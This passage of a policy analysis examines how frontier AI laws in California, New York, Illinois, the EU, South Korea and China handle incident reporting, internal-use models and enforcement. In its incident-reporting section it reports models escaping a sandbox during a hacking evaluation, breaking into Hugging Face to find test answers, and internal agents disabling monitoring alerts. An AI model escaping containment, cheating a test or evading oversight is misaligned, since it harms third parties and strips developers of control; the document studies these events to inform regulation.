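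Enforcing SB 53 requires technical judgment in two places. A court applying the good-faith exception for false statements can't decide what was reasonable without understanding the tests behind a statement. The penalty depends on severity, so the Attorney General's office also has to argue how dangerous a lapse was, even when nobody was hurt. The office can hire expert witnesses for a lawsuit, as it does in other fields, but they are of little use unless someone there first recognizes that an assessment is suspicious.

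An office that has handled present-harm cases is therefore reasonably well prepared to enforce the laws that California, New York and Illinois passed, but poorly prepared to enforce the stronger ones they considered. To enforce the bans on unreasonably risky models in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a state would have had to show, before any disaster occurred, that a developer's assessment was wrong. Before such a ban takes effect, the legislature should hire people who can make that case.

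## Setting up incident reporting

An enforcer that struggles to judge a developer's risk assessments relies heavily on being told when something goes wrong. AI laws aimed at present harms gave the people drafting frontier AI laws little to reuse for incident reporting. Older rules on data breaches, cyberattacks and self-driving cars are better models because most of them require a report before anyone is hurt. SB 53 mostly does not, and its reporting duty did not cover an AI break-in at another company in July 2026.

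### Channels in earlier laws

Colorado's 2024 act had the most developed reporting channel of the present-harm laws. A developer would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general, and every deployer it knew of, after its own testing showed that a system in use had probably caused discrimination or after a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. Deployers that discovered discrimination would also have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Ninety days is reasonable for reporting a pattern that may take months of hiring data to detect, but it is far too long for reporting a stolen model.

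Other present-harm laws have no reporting channel or send reports somewhere else. California's AB 2013 and SB 942, on training data and AI-generated content, require no incident reports. Under the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, the victim of an intimate deepfake reports it to the platform, which has 48 hours to remove it, and no one has to notify the government. SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to send the state a yearly count of how often they referred users to crisis services, starting in July 2027. These counts may reveal a trend, but they are too infrequent to help in an emergency.

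California's data-breach law, in force since 2003, is a more useful model for frontier AI legislation. A company must notify people when an unauthorized person acquires their unencrypted personal data, even if nobody has shown that the data was misused, for example to open a bank account in a customer's name. If the company notifies more than 500 Californians, it must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice.

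Cybersecurity rules set shorter reporting deadlines. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, lists several: 72 hours for a personal-data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, four business days for disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security. NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, even if they don't.

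Rules on self-driving cars are the closest precedent for reporting incidents with a model still in development, because they apply to tests. California's 2014 testing rules gave companies ten days to report a collision, even if it damaged only property. Companies also had to report each year how often their cars left self-driving mode because the software failed or the human driver had to take over, though most of these "disengagements" harmed nobody.

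### How California's channel works

Under SB 53, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. The law's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident involving its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. The EU's AI Act sets the same period for most "serious incidents". SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about foundation models below the compute threshold.

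The form has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer may amend its report if it learns more. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee added this shorter deadline, and reports at that stage would have gone to the attorney general.

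The state runs the channel through an existing body, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure portal there, according to Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Because the center works on cyber threats, it is a sensible place to report stolen model weights or an AI-run intrusion, but a less obvious place to report that a model has helped someone make a pathogen.

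Anyone can submit a report through the portal. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others. A member of the public also has to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. This is hard for someone who has no access to the developer's records and may not know that an AI model was involved.

Large developers use the same portal to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries cover a company's risk assessments rather than individual events, so a model's escape from a test might not appear in the next summary unless the company included it in an assessment.

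Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The office or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few companies train frontier models, readers may still be able to identify the developer involved in a well-known incident, and the office might have to leave out useful details to prevent this.

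### Faster clocks in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's deadline uses a "reasonable belief" standard. The clock can therefore start when a company has good grounds to think an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. California's clock starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company that is still investigating could argue that it has not yet discovered one.

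Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, says the state's emergency management and homeland security agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general. New York's reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York text quoted by IRMI, an insurance research publisher, has the same four fields as California's form, in nearly the same words, so a company could prepare one report for both states.

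A frontier law should use the 72-hour period, because someone can copy stolen weights in much less than 15 days. The shorter deadline makes the first report less complete. Three days after a breakout, a company may know that its model reached the internet but not what the model did there. That is acceptable if the company can correct the report later. Tech Jacks Solutions objects that AI incidents, unlike data breaches, have no established methods of detection and classification. That is a fair point, but a longer deadline would not solve the problem, because the reporting period begins only once a company notices the incident.

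### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares the July 2025 version of the bill, as the committee described it, with the enacted definition.

| Event | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or removes model weights without authorization | Reportable with or without harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
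| A catastrophic risk materializes | Reportable if harm results | Reportable if harm results |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

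Under the enacted law, deception is the only event that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If a catastrophic risk materialized, the state would almost certainly learn of it without a report, but the report could reveal that a model had contributed to it.

The rule on weights is the hardest to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that can give expert help with nerve agents, and the developer discovered the theft the next morning, SB 53 would not require a report to the state until the theft resulted in a death or an injury. That could be months later, when there is little chance of containing the copies. The 24-hour rule for warning of an imminent risk does not help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights does not count as one until someone has died or been injured.

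SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition of "critical safety incident". In the version published by FindLaw, a legal website, the theft of model weights also counts if it damages property. A theft that costs someone $10 million is therefore a critical safety incident in this chapter of the act but not in the other. The definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the chapter covers people whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. The difference looks like a drafting leftover, and a state copying SB 53 should choose one definition.

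### The Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI incident in July 2026 was the first prominent test of these definitions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained additional privileges, and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.

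The models then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and another previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026). Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the models reached five customer datasets.

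OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, although California's SB 53 did not require it to. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026) cites a Politico report that reached the same conclusion.

The text mostly supports the state. No published account suggests that anyone stole a frontier model's weights. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack among its catastrophic events, but this one did nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The incident was plainly a loss of control, since the models left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them and attacked another company. But a loss of control is reportable only if it is "causing death or bodily injury", and that condition is the main reason the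 incident fell outside the law.

It is less clear whether the deception category applies. SB 53 expressly excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED says this exclusion covers OpenAI's safety evaluation, but that reads it too broadly. The test was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and, as KQED also points out, nobody had asked the models to escape from it.

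A better argument for OpenAI is that its models broke through the company's controls without necessarily deceiving anyone there. A supporter of reporting could answer that a model deceives its developer when it takes privileges it was not supposed to have, and that an unplanned attack on another company demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both readings are possible, and a company could face a penalty for choosing the wrong one, so a drafter should replace "deceptive techniques" with wording that also covers a model that breaks through a control without deceiving anyone.

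An October disclosure may fit the deception category better. According to Boone, OpenAI found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but the incident would count only if the agents used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reporting channel is confidential.

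Data-breach law would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in either. It puts the duty on the company whose data the intruder took, in this case Hugging Face, and only if the data includes certain personal information. A frontier law could still borrow unauthorized access as the trigger for reporting, but require the developer of the intruding model to make the report.

### Where the gap came from

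This gap in SB 53 did not come from present-harm law. Even Colorado's act required slightly less proof of harm, since it covered discrimination that was "reasonably likely" to have occurred. The breach and cybersecurity rules were broader still.

The bill's history is a better explanation. Under the July 2025 version, a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" was reportable. Investigating an intrusion and replacing stolen credentials costs money, so the Hugging Face incident would probably have qualified. By September, a loss of control had to cause death or bodily injury to be reportable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The committee does not identify who asked for this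 change. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the overall weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

Some limits on reporting predate the late bargaining. The July version already required some damage before a loss of control became reportable, and it had the exclusion for evaluations. If OpenAI's models had reached the open internet and then stopped, even that version might not have required a report.

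The vetoed SB 1047 had a wider trigger for reporting. It would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including when a model acted on its own without a user's request or the developer's controls critically failed. The July incident fits that description well. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying Governor Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

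Other states have since copied the narrower definition. In KPMG's comparison, the three state laws share a definition under which unauthorized access to weights counts if it "results in death or bodily injury". George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center also describes the three laws as using shared definitions. New York and Illinois shortened the deadline, but because they copied the definition, an incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall outside their laws too.

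### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two airliners passing too close. The Hugging Face break-in did some harm, but it was a near miss compared with the catastrophes in SB 53. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions nuclear power, civil aviation and health care among the industries that already use incident reporting. It also warns that general-purpose models may develop unexpected capabilities after release and cause kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. This is a good reason not to rely only on a closed list like SB 53's.

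Aviation has one of the best-known incident reporting systems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA does not enforce aviation rules, so pilots have less reason to stay silent. SB 53 only partly separates collecting reports from enforcement. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but the act also lets the attorney general pass them on, which suggests that the attorney general, who enforces the act, can read them. A company might therefore describe a near miss vaguely.

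OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The state learned of the larger number only by investigating the company, which suggests that the current reporting channel misses a lot of useful information. If ten developers each reported 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive 800 reports, or about 15 a week. A small team of specialists could read that many, although volume is the usual objection to near-miss reporting.

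The volume would be much higher if developers had to report every alarm. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and its monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand. If one real escape happens each week and the software always catches it, the company gets that one real alarm and about 7,000 false ones. If it sent them all to the state, the real one would be hard to find. The law should require the company to investigate its alarms first and report only the events it has reasonable grounds to believe are real.

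Near-miss reporting can also reward poor monitoring, since a developer that misses incidents would appear safer than a careful competitor that finds them. California's disengagement reports had a similar problem, because a company that tested its cars on difficult city streets could look worse than one that stayed on easy roads. Good monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards for training and testing "require meaningful compute" and caused "great cost and delays" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A reporting duty works much better alongside a duty to monitor, which OpenAI asked California to add in August.

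Deleting "causing death or bodily injury" from SB 53 would make loss of control reportable even when no one is hurt, but the act does not define "loss of control". The term arguably covers an agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop, as well as one that breaks into another company. The injury requirement is a bad filter, but it does exclude the trivial cases.

A drafter could define reportable incidents as specific events, whether or not they injure anyone. A developer would have 72 hours to report that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights, that a model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems, or that a model had disabled a safeguard outside a test of that behavior. Developers could count less serious escapes and report the totals periodically, as self-driving car companies did with disengagements. A common definition would make the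 numbers comparable. Data breach laws, NIS2 and the rules for self-driving cars all offer parts of this design.

Someone in government would still have to decide which reports need urgent attention. Ziosi and colleagues include this sorting among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote their report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so at least one person there has already thought about the problem.

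## Building frontier duties into existing AI law: the EU, South Korea and China

California, New York and Illinois each wrote a separate frontier statute. The European Union and South Korea instead put duties for the most capable models inside a general AI law, and China extended a filing system it had built for recommendation algorithms. Drafters who add frontier duties to a general law can use its definitions, regulators and penalties, but they also take on its assumptions about when regulation starts and what counts as harm. Drafters of a separate statute avoid those assumptions but have to write or copy every part.

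A general AI law can still cover frontier AI broadly. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law. The rules may be weak on models that a developer never releases and on dangerous events that hurt nobody. Both problems come from the EU AI Act's origins in product-safety law.

### Intended purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. The EU already had a standard method for regulating products such as toys and machinery. A manufacturer states what a product is for, checks that it is safe for that purpose and puts a CE mark on it before selling it. National authorities then inspect products on the market. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites scholars who trace the Act to this tradition. The Act's definitions still include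 "CE marking", "recall" and "conformity assessment" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

The method depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use intended by its "provider" (the developer that puts it on the market), as specified in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A text-sorting program is therefore high-risk if its vendor sells it for ranking job applicants, but not if the vendor sells it for sorting customer emails. Colorado's 2024 act covered similar uses, but classified systems by what they did once deployed.

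General-purpose models did not fit this method because they have no particular purpose. If a model counted as high-risk because a customer might use it for hiring, its developer would have had to certify it for every use on the list. Otherwise, the company that knew most about the model might have had no duties. In 2023, the EU "scrambled to modify" its draft, according to CSIS. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the EU signed the Act in June 2024.

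### The chapter on general-purpose models

The compromise added a separate part, Chapter V, for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules on AI systems depend on the context of use, while the rules on general-purpose models apply "to the model itself". Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires the provider to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

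Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that this is the most concrete of several ways to identify such models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users or its access to tools, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

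The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot contest the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

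This combination is better than a fixed threshold alone, because the regulator can also regulate dangerous models below the threshold. Its weakness is that "most advanced" is a relative standard. Once a better model appears, the developer of a model that can help make a nerve agent could argue that its model no longer qualifies, even though it is still dangerous.

The table separates what Chapter V took from the rest of the Act, or from product law, and what its drafters had to create.

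| Element | Origin | Role in Chapter V |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Shared with the rest of the Act | Identifies the responsible company |
| Placing on the market | Product law | Generally starts the duties |
| Serious incident | Shared with the rest of the Act | Identifies the events to report |
| Harmonised standards | Product law | Will offer a way to show compliance |
| General-purpose model, systemic risk, compute threshold | New | Decide which models the chapter covers |
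| AI Office | New | Supervises models for the whole EU |
| Code of practice | New | Offers a way to show compliance until standards exist |

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which alone enforces Chapter V. The rest of the Act relied mainly on national market surveillance authorities, as product law does. Central enforcement makes more sense for frontier models because only a handful of companies make them and 27 countries would struggle to each hire a team of specialists.

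Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 stakeholders. The vice-chairs listed in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) include Marta Ziosi, lead author of the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53. The code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so by other adequate means. This resembles product law, which already lets companies show compliance by following harmonised standards, technical standards written at the Commission's request. These standards take years to write, and Article 55 lets developers rely on a code in the meantime, but only a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance.

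Product law also helped with the question of who is responsible for a modified model, which SB 53 leaves open. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, a substantially overhauled product may count as a new one. The Commission's guidelines apply this idea to AI. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less, so this test misses one of the most dangerous modifications. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly raises systemic risk.

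### Models used only inside the developer

Internal use is the harder of the two suspected misfits. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I* reproduces the Act's opening provisions, in which Article 1 covers placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Article 2, on the Act's scope, makes the same distinction. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a company's own use, so its absence from the rules on models looks deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a company could train a model far above the threshold, use it only internally for years and have no duties under Chapter V.

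The best evidence against this reading is in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. In its question-and-answer document, the European Commission reads the two sentences together to mean that the exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk.

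The Commission's formal guidelines of July 2025 are more cautious and omit the earlier statement that systemic-risk models can never use the exemption. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. These two conditions may exclude few internal uses, because a model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot, or helps train its own successor, is arguably essential to a product.

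Pistillo finds another argument for coverage more persuasive. Suppose an American developer gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on an unreleased model. The agent has tools and an interface, which makes it an AI system, and the company has put that system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties in Chapter V would therefore apply even though no customer has had access to the model.

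This argument has two weaknesses. It relies heavily on a recital, and under the case law that Pistillo cites, a recital can clarify an article but not override it. It also requires use in the EU. If the company ran the same agent only in San Francisco, it would have put nothing into service in the EU. Pistillo notes that the Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, such as research results sent to European staff. But that provision refers to systems, so it is less clear that it would trigger the duties for models.

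A developer might also invoke the Act's exemption for models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. It could describe using a model to help design more capable models as science, yet this is one of the riskiest internal uses. Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw in order to study it would be scientific, but using a model to speed up the training of commercial models would not.

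The analogy helps but leaves hard cases. Pistillo acknowledges that scientific projects can be very large, like the CERN particle collider, and that EU data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery made purely for science may also improve the next product.

The gap is smaller for models that a developer plans to release. According to the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and its provider must manage systemic risk from then on. Article 55 also expressly covers risks from development. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If most models come out within months, the duties usually also apply during the internal phase. However, a company becomes a "provider" only by placing a model on the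 market, so before release the Commission would be enforcing duties against a company that did not yet literally meet the definition.

The Act probably covers a frontier model that its developer uses in Europe, but it may well not cover one used only inside an American office. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. SB 53 avoids most of this argument by mentioning internal use directly. The EU could do the same by adding "or puts into service for its own use" to the rules on models, although this would not solve the territorial problem.

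### Dangerous events that have caused no harm

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

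This is much broader than SB 53's definition, but it still requires a result. Nobody was injured in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so California's rule on loss of control did not apply. But the agents reached customer datasets. If those contained Europeans' personal data, the break-in might have qualified under the third item, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. OpenAI could have answered that its models were still in testing, which the Act generally exempts until a model is on the market or in service. The uncertainty about unreleased models therefore also affects incident reporting.

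A true near miss is harder to fit into the definition. If an agent escaped its test environment and then stopped, none of the four results would have occurred. The theft of a model's weights is also hard to fit, because recital 97 states that a model is not an AI system on its own, so copying its weights is hardly a malfunction of an AI system. A lawyer could argue that losing such valuable files is serious harm to the developer's property, but this is a strained way to cover a major security threat.

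The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not fill the gap. Under Article 73, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This wording lowers the standard of proof for causation but still requires harm.

The code of practice is the best argument that the EU's rules cover some events before they hurt anyone. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarizes its reporting deadlines as two days for a disruption of operations, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Because a breach has its own deadline, a signatory would have good reason to report stolen weights even if nobody had misused them. The Future of Life Institute (2025),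 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The argument against this reading is that a voluntary code cannot change the Act. The Commission wrote that the code should not define the Act's key concepts, so a developer could maintain that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four results. The Commission could resolve this in guidance, but its September 2025 draft on incident reporting does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The draft aims to align with the OECD's work where possible, but that work does not settle the question either. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that the OECD found existing rules differ on whether near misses count.

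Developers also have a continuing duty to assess systemic risk, and a developer that ignored an escape during testing would find it hard to show that it had met this duty. But the duty does not require developers to report each event promptly, so the AI Office might learn about the escape months later.

A harm-based definition suits many ordinary products. If a toaster catches fire, a report can lead to a recall before thousands of others do, but nobody can recall stolen model weights. Still, the EU's product-law heritage only partly explains the gap, because California started with a separate statute and ended up with a narrower definition after legislative bargaining.

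### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, was the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main effects: later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of these changes settles when an internal model counts as being on the market or whether a near miss counts as a serious incident. The Omnibus also left *Recital 97* unchanged.

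The delay changes the order in which the Act takes effect. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, in August 2026. Many of the high-risk rules, which the Commission had proposed first, will not apply until 2027 or 2028. Chapter V reuses text from these older rules, but the EU will begin supervising frontier models with almost no experience of enforcing the high-risk rules in areas such as hiring or credit.

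The Omnibus also extends the AI Office's work into the older part of the law. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. A chatbot and the model behind it can now have one supervisor instead of two. If Pistillo is right that building a model into an internal system brings the model under Chapter V, this should also make enforcement easier, because the AI Office could examine both together. Here an office set up for general-purpose models helps enforce rules on present harms, whereas American drafters usually consider borrowing in the other direction.

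### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea put both kinds of regulation in one statute from the start. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly adopted in December 2024, took effect on January 22, 2026. The act consolidated 19 bills, according to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), and sets separate criteria for high-impact, generative and high-performance AI.

The high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk one. It covers AI that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in areas such as health care, energy, water supply and nuclear safety. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes high-performance AI as a separate class, defined partly by training computation of at least 10^26 operations. This threshold is the same as California's. Subordinate rules set it, so the government can change it without amending the act.

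An earlier Korean bill suggests that the frontier provisions were added later. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) describes a February 2023 proposal, merged from seven bills, that regulated "high-risk domain" AI. Its list included energy, drinking water, public health and nuclear facilities, all of which reappear in the final act's high-impact category. Korea's drafters seem to have kept this use-based list and added a class based on computation, much as the EU added Chapter V. Because the earlier bill had not passed, they could change anything that did not fit without amending a law in force.

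The two classes have different duties but share an enforcer. Article 32, on large-model safety, requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's lifecycle and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. Article 34, on high-impact AI, requires human oversight and plans for managing risk, explaining the system and protecting users. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the Minister of Science and ICT can investigate violations of either article and order a company to stop or correct them. Sharing this power makes sense because it works the same way for a hospital's diagnostic system as for a frontier model.

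The act may share the EU's difficulty with internal use. *The Law of Stop* quotes the act's definition of an AI business operator as a developer that "provides" AI or a business that provides products or services using it. A company that trains a model above the threshold but provides it to no one may fit neither description. Article 32's reference to the whole lifecycle supports a broader reading, but the article applies only to companies that meet the operator definition. The act has been in force for less than a year, too short to show whether putting both classes in one statute works.

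### China's algorithm registry

China has not enacted a comprehensive AI law, although one has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Regulators have instead issued a series of measures, including the three that Sheehan describes, which share a registry. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on synthetic content in January 2023 and those on generative AI in August 2023. Besides the security self-assessment, registration includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm and details of how it works, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

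The generative AI measures also carried over the power to inspect algorithm services from the two earlier sets of rules, as *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) notes. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public in 2023 after a filing and government approval.

Regulators could extend the registry easily, partly because its form collects information that any algorithm has. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) shows that four agencies issued the recommendation rules and seven issued the generative AI measures, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led on both.

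The registry also kept its original trigger, even though regulators soon replaced the definition written for deepfakes. All three measures require filings from services with "public opinion" attributes or a capacity for "social mobilization", meaning services that could influence what many people think or get them to act together. This test suits a news feed and can apply to a public chatbot, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can help design a pathogen. It also doesn't fit a model used only inside a company, which has no public to influence. The generative AI measures would exclude an unreleased model anyway, because they focus on services offered to the public in China.

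Chinese regulators could extend their registry to cover catastrophic risk by adding a compute threshold that triggers filing and a requirement to submit the results of dangerous-capability tests. They could keep the lead agency and much of the filing form, but officials would need enough expertise to judge the test results.

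## How much reuse saves

Reusing present-harm AI laws saved California's drafters very little writing. By the count below, only one of SB 53's 25 defined terms and main duties, the definition of an AI model, comes from a present-harm law. More than half come from SB 1047, the frontier bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Reuse might make a bill easier for legislators to draft and bargain over, cheaper for the state to staff and run, and easier for companies to comply with. The evidence is best for drafting, because anyone can compare the texts, and fairly good for the state's costs, because California publishes its budget requests. The evidence on bargaining is circumstantial, and there is almost none on compliance.

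### Where SB 53's text came from

The table compares SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, with earlier laws, bills and company documents. The main comparison is with the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed.

| Source | Defined terms | Developers' duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-harm AI law | Artificial intelligence model | None | 1 |
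| SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk; critical safety incident; frontier AI framework; frontier developer; model weight; covered employee | Publish and follow a framework; review it and publish changes; send the state summaries on internal use; avoid false statements; explain and keep redactions; report critical safety incidents; tell employees their rights; run an anonymous reporting channel | 14 |
| Other law or practice | Affiliate; foundation model; frontier model | Publish basic facts about each model; summarize its risk assessments; let employees report dangers without retaliation | 6 |
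| New text | Deploy; large frontier developer; property | Warn an authority within 24 hours of an imminent danger | 4 |

The count includes the 12 terms defined in SB 53's frontier chapter, one defined only in its whistleblower chapter, and 12 duties that a developer could break separately. Each item is credited to the earlier text with the closest wording or, if no wording is close, the closest requirement. If two texts match equally well, the older one gets the credit. "Other law or practice" means federal and EU rules on AI models, general business and labor law, and documents that AI companies had already published.

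Some of the matches with SB 1047 are nearly word for word. Both require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and quarterly reports to the company's directors. Other matches are looser. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk" and set different damage thresholds, but it listed similar dangers and made similar exceptions for public information and for harm from other software.

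Several assignments are debatable:

- **The definition of AI** comes from AB 2885, but it probably reached SB 53 through SB 1047. Crediting the route instead of the origin would leave present-harm law with nothing.
- **The framework duty** resembles SB 1047's "safety and security protocol", though some companies had published such documents before that bill existed. Most of the ten topics a framework must cover come from company practice.
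- **The summaries on internal use** have only a rough precedent. SB 1047 would have required a yearly compliance statement that included the results of a risk assessment, with the first one due within 30 days of internal use beyond training and testing.
- **The revenue test** for large developers counts as new, but it resembles a test in California's consumer privacy law, which is not an AI law.

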